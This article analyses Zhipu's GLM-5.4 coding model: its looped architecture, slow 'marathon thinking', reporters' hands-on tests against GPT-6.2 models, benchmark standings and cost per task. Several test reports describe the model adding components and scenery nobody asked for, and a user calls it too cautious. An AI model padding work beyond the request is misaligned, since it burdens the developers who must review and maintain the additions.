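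The best reply is that larger models usually differ in more than depth. Developers can also enlarge a mixture-of-experts model by adding experts, which lets it store more knowledge but does not give it more steps in which to use that knowledge. A deeper model could therefore match a much larger one at mathematics or debugging while storing fewer facts. This more modest claim can be tested. If it is true, GLM-5.4 should do well on long reasoning tasks but score noticeably lower than models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters on tests of factual knowledge, such as AA-Omniscience.

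Zhipu compared its 30-billion-parameter looped model only with an ordinary model of the same size, so the experiment cannot establish whether the claim is true. To support it, Zhipu would have to show that the looped model matched an ordinary model of 80 to 120 billion parameters. Training that larger model with the same data and methods would cost much less than training a new flagship. LoopCoder's results give the general idea some support, but they don't show anything close to a factor of four.

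GLM-5.5, which should have about 3 trillion parameters, may provide a better comparison. If it is clearly better than GLM-5.4, the claim will look exaggerated, although newer data and training would probably also help the new model. Zhipu is building it, which suggests that the company does not regard a loop as a full substitute for size.

### Speed and marathon thinking

Zhipu advertises speeds of up to 200 tokens per second at quiet times and 70 to 80 at peak load. It attributes some of this to fused kernels, programs that combine several operations on a chip so that intermediate results don't have to travel to memory and back. GLM-5.3 produced 80,000 tokens in an average DeepSWE attempt. GLM-5.4 would need just under seven minutes to write that many at top speed and 17 to 19 minutes at peak load. Peak load probably overlaps with the hours when Zhipu charges twice as many credits, so an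 afternoon user in China may pay double while the model runs at less than half its top speed.

The time needed for a task also depends on how much the model writes, and GLM-5.4's main weakness is that it easily falls into very long stretches of reasoning, in which it repeatedly rechecks and corrects itself. Zhipu calls this "marathon thinking" in English. The Chinese name, 雷霆大思考, means roughly "thunderous deep thinking". If GLM-5.4 wrote five times as much as GLM-5.3 on the same job, the writing alone would take 33 minutes at the top speed and about an hour and a half at peak load. Early testers found the model very slow.

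In the announcement quoted by 罗, Zhipu says that this long thinking keeps improving the results, and that it has always wanted its models to correct themselves on long tasks. GLM-5.3's sharp drop on the Intelligence Index at low effort gives this some support, but some of the extra thinking may still be wasted. Zhipu could show how much by publishing GLM-5.4's scores, token counts and running times at low, high and max effort. If the score stopped rising long before the token count did, most of the long thinking would be wasted.

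GLM-5.4's long thinking is compatible with the 30-billion-parameter experiment, in which the loop made answers shorter. The experiment used questions with short final answers, while GLM-5.4 often works on open-ended projects, where there is always something more to check. Later training may also have rewarded long self-correction enough to outweigh any shortening from the loop. If so, the model is slow mainly because of how Zhipu trained it to reason, and the second pass only adds to the computation needed for each token.

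*GLM-5.4 Explained* (Aleinikov, 2026) recommends a lower effort level for simple requests, because the model may otherwise run out of time on trivial ones. Lower effort shortens the written reasoning but probably does not change the number of passes. Zhipu says its next step is a loop that gives difficult tokens more passes and easy ones fewer. The Universal Transformer had such a mechanism in 2018. Zhipu's loop could reduce the computing spent on a routine bracket or variable name, but it would not necessarily stop the model from writing too much.

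### Generalized coding

Zhipu presents GLM-5.4 as the beginning of what it calls generalized coding, which means using code to make many things besides software. The launch demonstrations include a music video with its own narration, a six-axis robot arm, a complete game and an interactive 3D scene. The model built the arm in FreeCAD, a free mechanical design program. It made the 3D scene with shaders, small programs that control how a graphics chip draws each part of an image.

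These tasks use the same loop of model and tools as the repair of a discount code. To design the arm, an agent can write a script that creates each part, run it in FreeCAD and save a picture of the result. Unlike GLM-5.3, GLM-5.4 can look at that picture, notice that a joint is in the wrong place and change the script. Image input may therefore matter as much as the loop for these tasks. According to 钛媒体, the model also accepts video, which would let it check movement too.

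Working through code has an advantage over generating a picture or video directly, because the user can edit the result. A designer can make the robot's forearm 20 millimeters longer by changing one number, and an editor can correct a figure in an animated chart without starting again. 李 makes the same point about an exhibition hall, a trading game and a short film that the magazine's testers had the model build.

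As with GLM-5.1's Linux desktop, Zhipu chose what to show, so readers can't tell from the demonstrations how often the model succeeds. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, a company that tries 22 times has a 90% chance of getting at least one good result to show, while a subscriber who tries once has a 10% chance of success. Publishing the first five attempts at each task, including the failures, would have been much more informative.

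Some faults may also not show in a video. A robot arm may look convincing even if two parts collide when it bends or a motor does not fit in its housing. A game may work for the minute shown, then fail when the player saves it. DeepSWE uses hidden tests to catch such failures in ordinary software, but Zhipu published no equivalent tests for its demonstrations. An engineer could check the arm by measuring the clearances and moving every joint through its full range.

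Common coding benchmarks would miss many improvements in this area. SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE test changes to existing software projects, and they don't measure whether a scene looks good or a machine part would work. GLM-5.4 could be much better than GLM-5.3 at games and 3D design and still gain only a few points on these tests. It could also gain many points without improving much at games or 3D design, so a music video is very little help to a developer who wants to know how well the model fixes bugs in a large codebase.

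## Tests by developers and reporters in the first days

People began testing GLM-5.4 within hours of its release, mostly by asking it for visual output. Chinese reporters had it build 3D scenes, games and videos, and Willison had it draw a pelican. AICodeKing, a YouTube reviewer of coding models, timed a preview version on six tasks. The reporters generally liked the finished work, but they waited hours for some of it.

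### Three jobs against GPT-6.2 Astra

李 published the most detailed comparison on the Chinese technology site Leiphone on 1 December. It describes three jobs that the site's testers gave to both GLM-5.4 in ZCode and OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in Codex. All three were about trade and the APEC forum of Pacific economies, and each ended with a request for changes. 李 doesn't give the effort level used for either model.

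For the first task, the models received a photograph of Shenzhen's Civic Center and had to build it in 3D, with exhibition areas, day and night views and an automatic tour. They then had to double the floor area of one exhibition without changing the rest. GLM-5.4 wrote the scene with Three.js, a library for 3D graphics in web browsers, and added a skyline, a plaza and rows of trees. It used the same layout figures to draw a plan with measurements, then opened the exported model in the design program Blender to check its structure and materials. Astra built a tidier model on a small base, with a clear index beside it.

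The next job was a browser game in which the player runs a Shenzhen export company for 12 rounds and ships orders to five destinations. The follow-up task was to close the Vancouver route in rounds 6 and 7 without losing goods already at sea or breaking older saved games. This task comes closest to ordinary software work, because a careless edit could easily corrupt a saved game. 李 reports on the layout rather than on how the models handled the change. GLM-5.4 put the map, orders and stock on one screen, while players had to scroll through Astra's version.

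The last job was a 60-second film about an export order, made entirely with code. Both models delivered 1,800 frames at the right resolution and correctly showed a process shrinking from five days to four. The testers found Astra's film easier to read and GLM-5.4's livelier.

They preferred GLM-5.4's design in all three jobs. 李 mentions no blind comparison, so the testers probably knew which model had made what. If they had chosen at random, one model or the other would still have won all three jobs one time in four. The three verdicts are also not fully independent, since people who like glowing night scenes will like them in both a film and an exhibition hall. The models tied on the film's length, format and figures, which are not matters of taste.

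### Detail that nobody asked for

On 27 November 钛媒体 published a less favorable test by a writer for the Chinese outlet Guangzhui Intelligence, who regularly used GLM-5.3-Flash and was disappointed with GLM-5.4. The writer compared GLM-5.4 with GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on four tasks: designing a 3D gym, recreating the Hanging Gardens of Babylon, copying the home page of x.ai from a screen recording, and remaking *Papa's Burgeria*, a game in which the player runs several kitchen stations at once. GLM-5.3-Flash replaced GLM-5.3 where the task involved images or video.

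The gym had to make sense to someone exercising in it. GLM-5.4's had plenty of equipment in clearly separated zones, but the model spent more than ten minutes reasoning before it began, much of it on trees and roads outside, according to the tester. The tester compared it to a programmer who adds components to a small feature and leaves others to maintain them. GLM-5.3 built a sparser gym and put exercise balls between two weight-training areas, where they could roll under people's feet. Its picture also flickered, and it didn't fix this. GLM-5.3 accepts only text and could not view the picture, so part of GLM-5.4's advantage here may come from its image input rather than better programming.

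Sol made the smoothest gym, with the least equipment, in ten minutes. It also added a web page explaining the zones and the design, which the tester found useful although nobody had asked for it either. The complaint about GLM-5.4 is therefore partly a matter of taste, though a page of notes is easier to delete than scenery built into the gym.

GLM-5.4 did best on the gardens. It covered the terraces in deep blue glaze and surrounded them with canals and a desert city. The tester first thought the blue was a mistake, then learned that the Babylonians had used blue glazed brick on the Ishtar Gate. GLM-5.3's version was much rougher, with a waterfall that flowed upward. Sol's was closer to how the tester had imagined the gardens, and took less than a sixth of the time. GLM-5.4 reproduced every element of the home page but spent effort building things from scratch, and the wait was long enough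 for the tester to eat and sleep.

星海情报局's *AI用上“聚能环”，一节更比六节强？* (2026) describes the same habit as a strength. Its tester used ZCode to make an animated scroll in the style of *Along the River During the Qingming Festival*, a famous Chinese painting of city life. The prompt asked for six pedestrians and two boats, and GLM-5.4 added many more of both. It also got a difficult detail right by showing a boat disappear behind the bridge and come out on the other side while people walked across above it. The tester had also planned a V8 engine that students could start and take apart, but ended up with only the scroll. The engine would have been a better test of precision because its parts have to fit together and move in the right order, whereas a scroll can have a few extra boats without being spoiled.

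快科技 published another enthusiastic account on 26 November. Its tester asked for a short video about the history of the pelican drawing test, without naming any tools. GLM-5.4 used code to produce the script, narration, editing and music in one attempt. One picture of a leaderboard had a small fault, which the model pointed out in its reply. The model also built a rocket in the machine-building game *Besiege*, and the rocket reached space on its first launch. Even a model that succeeded at such jobs only half the time would complete both on the first try one time in four.

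### How long the jobs took

The running times depend much less on taste.

| Job | GLM-5.4 | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| KingBench 4, six tasks | 431 minutes | 109 minutes (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| Trading game, with changes | 385 minutes | 20.7 minutes (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Hanging Gardens | more than 2 hours | under 20 minutes (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| 3D gym | more than 10 minutes of thinking before it started | 10 minutes in all (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
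| Rocket in *Besiege* | nearly 2 hours | – |
| Extracting an icon from a file | unfinished after 7 minutes | – |

A dash means the tester gave no time for another model. 快科技's tester would have expected any other model to finish the icon within two minutes.

KingBench 4 is AICodeKing's own set of tasks. MindStudio, which sells software for building AI applications, describes the previous edition as a fixed set of coding prompts given to every model in the same form. The hardest task was to build a working 3D wristwatch with two time zones. GLM-5.3 scored 7 out of 10 on it, and most models scored 4 or lower. Tabbit (2026) gives GLM-5.3's total as 73 out of 80, the highest on record, but could not recheck the original and notes that the raw outputs were not public. If both figures are right, GLM-5.3 lost only four points on the other seven tasks, which left little room for a better model to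 stand out.

On the new edition, the GLM-5.4 preview made 1,128 requests and Google's Gemini 4 Neon made 244. GLM-5.4 averaged about 23 seconds per request and Neon about 27, so GLM-5.4 took longer overall only because it made more requests. It needed 431 minutes for the six tasks, but would have needed 93 if it had made 244 requests at the same pace.

Leiphone's figures for the trading game show a somewhat different pattern, because they include the amount of text.

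| | GLM-5.4 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 183 | 39 | 4.7 |
| Output tokens per request | 2,820 | 667 | 4.2 |
| Output tokens in total | 516,000 | 26,000 | 20 |
| Running time in minutes | 385 | 20.7 | 19 |
| Output tokens per second | 22 | 21 | 1.1 |

GLM-5.4 produced text at about the same rate as Astra but wrote twenty times as much. It made nearly five times as many requests, as on KingBench, and each reply was also about four times as long. A request here took GLM-5.4 about two minutes on average and Astra 32 seconds. The gap was similar on the other two jobs, which each took GLM-5.4 more than six hours and Astra 21 to 26 minutes. Across all three jobs, GLM-5.4 wrote about 1.48 million tokens and Astra about 76,000.

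The extra text uses part of subscribers' quota and takes them more time. At the rates for GLM-5.3, 1.48 million output tokens use about 3,550 credits at peak hours, nearly a quarter of the enlarged weekly allowance on the Lite plan. The input from hundreds of requests uses additional credits.

### Why GLM-5.4 was slow

The testers mostly blamed the new architecture. 快科技's tester wrote that Zhipu was still suffering the consequences of its first attempt at a looped model, which kept going back to think again. But the loop runs inside the network, so it does not send the model back to its written reasoning or create extra requests. It increases the number of layer runs by 36%, far too little to explain a job that took 19 times as long.

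Earlier Zhipu models also produced long outputs. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* reports that GLM-5.3 wrote 170 million tokens on the August version of the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 72 million for comparable models. On Zhipu's Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3-Flash, a user complained that the model thought at length about a math problem and could not stop. The user suspected that the cause was how the model compresses its index of earlier text. Neither model has a loop, so Zhipu's training methods are a more likely cause than the loop.

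Those methods have favored persistence since at least GLM-5.1, which Zhipu designed to revise its strategy hundreds of times, according to *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks*. Such a model also has to stop at the right point. On a coding task it can work until the tests pass, but a scene such as an exhibition hall has no equivalent test, so the model can keep adding details such as rows of trees.

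快科技's tester had forbidden GLM-5.4 to try the rocket launch in the game, so the model used its extra thinking to work through the launch in its written reasoning, down to which button to press at which second. This took a long time, but the rocket flew. The long reasoning was a sensible response to the restriction, while the seven minutes the model spent on an icon are harder to justify.

#### Slow service

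钛媒体's tester suspected that Zhipu was also throttling the model because of a chip shortage. Leiphone's figures give this some support. GLM-5.4 averaged 22 tokens per second, much lower than the 70 to 80 that Zhipu advertises at peak load. That average includes the time spent running the game and reading the history, so GLM-5.4 must have written somewhat faster. But Astra took only 32 seconds per request in total. Even if GLM-5.4 spent that long per request on things other than writing, it wrote only about 30 tokens per second.

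李's running times exclude waits caused by interruptions, so outages don't explain the difference. GLM-5.4 may have run longer checks on its game than Astra did, which would account for part of it. Running the same job at midday and at midnight in China would show how much the load on Zhipu's service affects running time.

The next table gives rough estimates of how long GLM-5.4 would have taken on the trading game if only one thing had been different.

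| Change | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| None | 385 minutes |
| No loop, if the loop slows the whole job by 36% | 283 minutes |
| Writing at 70 tokens per second, plus 32 seconds per request for other work | 220 minutes |
| Replies as short as Astra's | 91 minutes |
| As few requests as Astra | 82 minutes |

With both shorter replies and fewer requests, the job would have taken about 19 minutes. Slow service may have added a couple of hours to the test, but even at the advertised speed, GLM-5.4 would have taken about ten times as long as Astra. The number of steps and the length of each reply affect the total time most. Long thinking is not the only cause of delay, since the preview took many short steps on KingBench and was still slow.

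#### Shorter answers in the small experiment

Leiphone's results do not contradict Zhipu's 30-billion-parameter experiment, in which the model gave shorter answers with the loop than without it. Leiphone compared GLM-5.4 with Astra, another company's model. GLM-5.4 could write 12% less than it would without its loop and still write twenty times as much as Astra.

An agent's total output also depends on how many requests it makes. If each reply were 12% shorter but the model made 4.7 times as many requests, the total would be more than four times as large. To find out whether GLM-5.4 writes more than GLM-5.3, someone would have to log both models on the same long job in the same harness.

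### Whether lower effort helps

Aleinikov writes that GLM-5.4 runs at max effort by default in Claude Code and Codex. He relied on Zhipu's documents and other developers' experience rather than his own tests. If ZCode has the same default, the Leiphone testers may have used max effort without choosing it. That would be consistent with the long replies, but there are no running times at a lower effort level to compare with those above.

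Willison tried all three effort levels (low, high and max) on a very small task. He regularly asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as SVG, a format that describes a picture in code. He sent the prompt through his own program, so GLM-5.4 worked without a coding agent's tools and could not inspect its drawing. At max effort, it drew a recognizable pelican on a bicycle that did not look steerable. Willison then ran GLM-5.3 for the first time and found that its drawings looked similar in quality at all three levels.

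The drawings show no large improvement, and one drawing per level is too few to detect a small one. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 drew in a distinctive, colorful style, while the drawings by GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 look more like those from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base model, so the change in style must have come from post-training. On this task, that made a more visible difference than everything Zhipu added in GLM-5.4, including the loop and image input.

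The best available evidence of how lower effort would affect long jobs comes from GLM-5.3. Low effort cut its output on the Intelligence Index by slightly more than half, but also lowered its score considerably. The same reduction in output would shorten GLM-5.4's work on the trading game from 385 minutes to about 180, still almost nine times as long as Astra took. Lower effort would probably save time, but not enough to make GLM-5.4 a fast model, and the result might be worse.

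The loss should matter least on simple requests. A developer who wants to extract an icon or rename a variable has little to gain from max effort and can easily see whether the result is right. On a difficult bug, a failed quick attempt may waste more time than it saves. Aleinikov suggests keeping GLM-5.3 or another fast model for small edits and using GLM-5.4 for deep debugging, mechanical design and work from screenshots. The timings support the advice about small edits, but there is much less evidence for the advice about debugging.

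### Changes to existing code

The reporters' tasks all started without existing code, whereas programmers spend much of their time changing software that other people wrote. The early evidence on this kind of work is mostly anecdotal. 快科技's tester mentions a user on X who said that GLM-5.4 found many flaws that Anthropic's Fable had missed. That user considered GLM-5.4 the best open-weight model, although Zhipu had not yet released the weights. Another user called it extremely capable but too cautious.

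The claim about Fable is interesting because a model that repeatedly checks its work might well notice subtle faults, but the claim comes without the code, the number of flaws or the number of false alarms. A model that reports 30 flaws, 10 of them real, finds two more real flaws than a model that reports eight, all real, but it also leaves the developer with 20 false alarms to investigate.

Zhipu employees told the same tester that a colleague who had never written code had used the company's models to build an inspection system for a construction site. It checks pictures from the site's cameras every half hour and sends someone to look at possible hazards. The system is more useful than a rocket in a game, but the account comes from the company. Because the system was new, it doesn't show how well the model performs on a large codebase either.

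The gap in running time may be smaller on ordinary bug fixes. On DeepSWE, where each task has a definite goal, GLM-5.3 wrote only about a third more per attempt than GPT-5.6 Sol. If GLM-5.4 behaves the same way, its twentyfold output on the trading game is more typical of open-ended creative work than of programming in general. But GLM-5.4 may not behave the same way, since it had still not finished the icon after seven minutes, even though that task had an obvious end.

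Unrequested additions to an existing project could do more harm than trees outside a gym, which a viewer can ignore. A developer who asks for a small fix and receives several new components has to read and test them, then decide whether to keep them. Even if a change passes every test, the project's maintainers might still reject it.

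## GLM-5.4 against Western and Chinese models in December 2026

GLM-5.4 had no known score on any standard benchmark by 5 December, three days after Zhipu opened the API. These benchmarks include Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and coding-agent tests, DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierSWE and Code Arena, where users choose between web pages made by different models. Artificial Analysis published its articles on the latest OpenAI and Google models on 17 and 18 November, the week before GLM-5.4 came out.

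Three days is a short time to test a model this slow. A full DeepSWE run has 452 attempts, which would take 11 days if run one after another at GLM-5.3's average of 35 minutes each. Testers run many attempts at once, but time limits could still lower GLM-5.4's score by cutting off tasks it would eventually have solved.

The table gives the latest known result for an earlier GLM model on each test. None of these scores belongs to GLM-5.4.

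| Test | Model tested | Result | Run by | Date in 2026 | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5 | GLM-5.3 | 32 | Artificial Analysis | October | max |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | GLM-5.3 | 69.0% | Datacurve | August or later | – |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | GLM-5.3 | 28.3% | Zhipu | August | – |
| FrontierSWE | GLM-5.3 | 2nd place | FrontierSWE | August or later | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GLM-5.2 | 62.1% | Zhipu | June | – |
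| Code Arena, web development | GLM-5.2 | 2nd place | Code Arena | Mid-2026 | – |

A dash means no effort level is known. Datacurve ran every model in mini-swe-agent, while Zhipu chose the settings for its own runs. The Code Arena rank comes from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article about GLM-5.2.

### The Western models

When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Three weeks later it scored 59 but was behind four newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

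OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that it scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57, so its score should be about 62. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored 57.

These scores cover much more than programming. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Coding Agent Index, which tests models inside coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives equal weight to three tests: FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of 124 technical questions about software projects. Each model attempts every task three times.

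Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon scored 59 on this index in Google's Antigravity CLI. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 58 in Claude Code, and Carbon scored 55 in Antigravity. A one-point lead over 322 tasks means little, but Neon was much cheaper at $6.86 per task, compared with $12.61 for Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2. Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), promised leading performance on complex coding at a lower cost, and these figures support the promise.

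OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also advertises better coding, but the results support this less clearly. Astra matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the Coding Agent Index, and Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol. However, Sol lost 14 points on SWE-Atlas-QnA, one of the three tests averaged in the index, because it left out key facts more often. That alone would lower the index by almost five points, so Sol must have gained about five points in total on the other two tests, which involve more programming.

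### The Chinese models

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the October index, the highest of any model that Artificial Analysis counts as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came next in that group with 32 each. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 36.

Kimi's results varied between tests much more than its overall score reflects. It came first among all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, ahead of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But on FrontierCode, it scored no higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight model at 28%, while Opus 5.5 scored 46%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% against GPT-6 Astra's 63%.

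Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* lists Kimi at 49 on the Coding Agent Index in Moonshot's own harness, Kimi Code CLI, nine points below Fable 5.2 in Claude Code. Kimi trails Fable 5.2 by 19 points on the Intelligence Index, so it is much closer to the leader in coding than overall.

This section has no version 5 scores for the latest models from Alibaba's Qwen series or from MiniMax, but the October results limit what some of them could have scored. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest score among models with released weights, at 32. Any Qwen or MiniMax model with released weights in that comparison therefore scored 32 or less, as did DeepSeek V4 Pro if Artificial Analysis retested it. Closed Chinese models could have scored higher, though the six best models in October were all American.

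The Chinese models looked much stronger on the previous version of the index. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader was three points on version 4.3 and 12 on version 5. Artificial Analysis gives 60% of the weight in version 5 to tests with private tasks or held-back answers. The wider gap could reflect the same pattern as in the spring, when Zhipu's models did worse on unfamiliar tests. Kimi's results also fit this pattern, since it leads on Terminal-Bench, a family of tests that every developer knows well, and trails on FrontierCode, where the tasks are private.

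The new tests are also harder, which can widen a gap between models without any tuning. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 29 points between its low and max effort levels on version 5, compared with 20 on version 4.3. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gain doubled from 10 points to 20. Each comparison is within one model, so familiarity with the tests can't explain the larger gains. But multiplying a three-point gap by the same 1.5 to 2 would make it about six points at most. The gap grew to 12, so harder tests would leave part of the change unexplained.

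### Scores side by side

The next table adds AA-3D, in which people rate interactive 3D scenes that the models build. Its scores are Elo ratings.

| Model | Intelligence Index v5 | Coding Agent Index, with harness | AA-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 58 (Claude Code) | 1271 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | – | 1318 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 59 (Antigravity CLI) | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 55 (Antigravity CLI) | – |
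| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 58 (Claude Code) | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | – | 1259 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 49 (Kimi Code CLI) | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28 | – | – |
| **GLM-5.4** | – | – | – |

A dash means no score was found. The Intelligence Index scores are for each model's max effort level where one exists, except for Neon (xhigh) and Carbon (high). On the Coding Agent Index, Fable 5.2 ran at xhigh, and Kimi's score is from version 2.1 of the index. The article on Neon doesn't name a version, but Fable 5.2 scores 58 in both sources, so the scores are probably comparable.

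### The claims about Kimi and the US models

Before anyone had benchmarked GLM-5.4, users of the preview rated it above Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to 东方财富网, and 快科技 predicted that it would not match Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. The index shows how much GLM-5.4 would have to improve on GLM-5.3 to beat Kimi K3.1 Pro or to match the other two models.

GLM-5.4 would need to gain 14 points to match Kimi K3.1 Pro. If version 5 of the index stretches differences by 1.5 to 2 times, that is equivalent to about seven to ten points on older versions, where scores were closer together. On those versions, GLM-5.2 gained 11 points over GLM-5.1, and GLM-5.3 gained seven over GLM-5.2. The preview users' opinion is therefore plausible, since it requires an improvement of the usual size for this series. If correct, it would also give some support to Zhipu's claim, reported by 송, that GLM-5.4 matches models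 of Kimi's size.

To match Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 50 in October, GLM-5.4 would need to gain 18 points over GLM-5.3, or about nine to 12 on the older scale. That would be at the top of the range for earlier GLM releases. Matching Opus 5.5 would take 27 points, or 14 to 18 on the older scale, which is more than Zhipu has gained in any single step since GLM-5.1. 快科技's prediction is therefore fairly likely to hold for Opus 5.5 and less so for Argon.

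If GLM-5.4 repeated either of the two previous gains, it would score between 42 and 54, at least 11 points below Fable 5.2. This is only an extrapolation from two releases, and GLM-5.4 came from a different kind of change.

### What a finished task costs

OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, nine times the $4.40 that Zhipu charges for GLM-5.4. The total cost of a long coding job doesn't differ by that much, because most of the bill is for input and Western companies have sharply cut the price of cached input. Fable 5.2's 98% discount brings cached input to $0.16 per million tokens, less than the $0.26 that Zhipu charges.

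The next table prices one DeepSWE-sized job for four models, again with 9.6 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 80,000 output tokens.

| Model | New input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $3.94 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 | $5.38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.16 | $40.00 | $12.26 |
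| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $14.34 |

With equal token counts, Astra costs 3.6 times as much as GLM-5.4, and Neon costs 37% more than GLM-5.4. GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 for input and $10 for output, would cost about $3.58 if OpenAI gives it the same 95% discount on cached input that Astra gets. It would then be cheaper than GLM-5.4 at Zhipu's prices, but not at Prime Intellect's.

GLM-5.3 cost $3.94 per attempt on DeepSWE and succeeded 69% of the time, so each success cost $5.71. If GLM-5.4 raised the success rate to 80% with the same number of tokens, each success would cost $4.93. If it reached 80% but used twice as many tokens, each success would cost $9.85, so GLM-5.4 could be better than GLM-5.3 at coding and still be worse value.

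#### A job with GLM-5.4's own token count

In Leiphone's trading game test, GLM-5.4 wrote 516,000 tokens, which cost $2.27 at API prices, while Astra wrote 26,000, which cost $1.04. GLM-5.4 has a far lower price per token, but it cost more than twice as much for this job because it wrote about 20 times as many tokens.

Counting input tokens would probably widen the cost difference. The article gives no input counts, but GLM-5.4 made 183 requests and Astra made 39. If each request re-sent an average of 50,000 cached tokens, GLM-5.4 would use 9.15 million of them and Astra 1.95 million. That would add $2.38 to GLM-5.4's bill and $0.78 to Astra's, for totals of $4.65 and $1.82. The testers preferred GLM-5.4's game, so some customers might consider the extra $2.83 well spent, though they would also have to wait six hours for the game.

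The difference may be smaller on ordinary bug fixes.

#### Cost on the Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index provides a broader comparison, but only for GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis calculates each model's cost per task by dividing the total cost of its tokens by the number of tasks.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash (max) | 28 | $0.58 | 42.7 |
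| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 57 | about $0.94 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | 35 | $0.98 | – |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | 32 | $5.01 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | 61 | $6.44 | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60 | $7.76 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $10.04 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 65 | $26.54 | 44.1 |

The figures for Opus 5.5 are from October. Sol's cost is an estimate based on Artificial Analysis, which puts it at about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's $6.24. Carbon's cost is based on its standard price and excludes a discount that ran until the end of November.

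GLM-5.3 does badly in this comparison. Sol scored 25 points more for about a fifth of the cost. Even at low effort, Opus 5.5 scored slightly more, also for about a fifth of the cost. Neon at high effort matched Carbon for less than half the cost, so it must have cost under $3.88 per task, which is also less than GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's low token prices helped it very little because it used so many tokens to reach a modest score.

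In the summer, GLM-5.3 scored almost as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE at less than half the cost. But OpenAI's newer Sol models are much cheaper to run for their level of performance, and the new index includes a lot of scientific and office work, where GLM-5.3 is weaker than in coding. That work matters less to programmers, so the table probably makes GLM-5.3 look like a worse deal for software work than it is.

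Zhipu's best-value model is the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*, it scored 28, only four points below GLM-5.3, for less than an eighth of the cost, but took 16 minutes longer on an average task. Moonshot's models are not obviously cheaper than Zhipu's. Kimi K3 cost $3 for input and $15 for output in July, according to the website Amplifying, and no cost per task is known for K3.1 Pro.

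#### Subscriptions and the developer's time

The Coding Plan makes GLM-5.4 far cheaper for people who can use it. With the enlarged allowance, four weeks of the Max tier cover about 720 jobs the size of DeepSWE tasks outside peak hours, if GLM-5.4 uses as many tokens as GLM-5.3. Each job then costs $0.23, or $0.34 per success at GLM-5.3's success rate, but only for subscribers who use the whole allowance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell subscriptions, so the fair comparison for an individual developer is between plans, and no one has measured how many finished tasks each plan provides.

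For many developers, their own time costs more than the tokens. Suppose checking a proposed change takes ten minutes and the developer's time is worth $60 an hour. Each attempt then costs $10 to check, whether or not it is acceptable. GLM-5.3 scored at most 28% on FrontierCode and Opus 5.5 scored 46%. If we treat these scores as success rates, which is only roughly right, an acceptable change costs at least $36 in checking with GLM-5.3 and about $22 with Opus 5.5. The $14 difference is more than the total cost of an average Opus 5.5 task on the Coding Agent Index. Cheap tokens are therefore most useful where software can do the checking, such as in projects with good automatic tests.

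### The gap in coding, other agent work and design

GLM-5.3 scores about half as high as Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index, a gap of 33 points. GLM-5.4 is presumably closer, but no one has measured by how much. The gap also depends heavily on the kind of work.

**In coding**, the GLM series is closest to the leaders on tasks with a clear goal. GLM-5.3 was less than four points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE, but at least 18 points behind Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode. Part of this difference is because Opus 5.5 is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest is probably because DeepSWE checks only how the finished program behaves, while FrontierCode also gives no credit for working code that a maintainer would reject.

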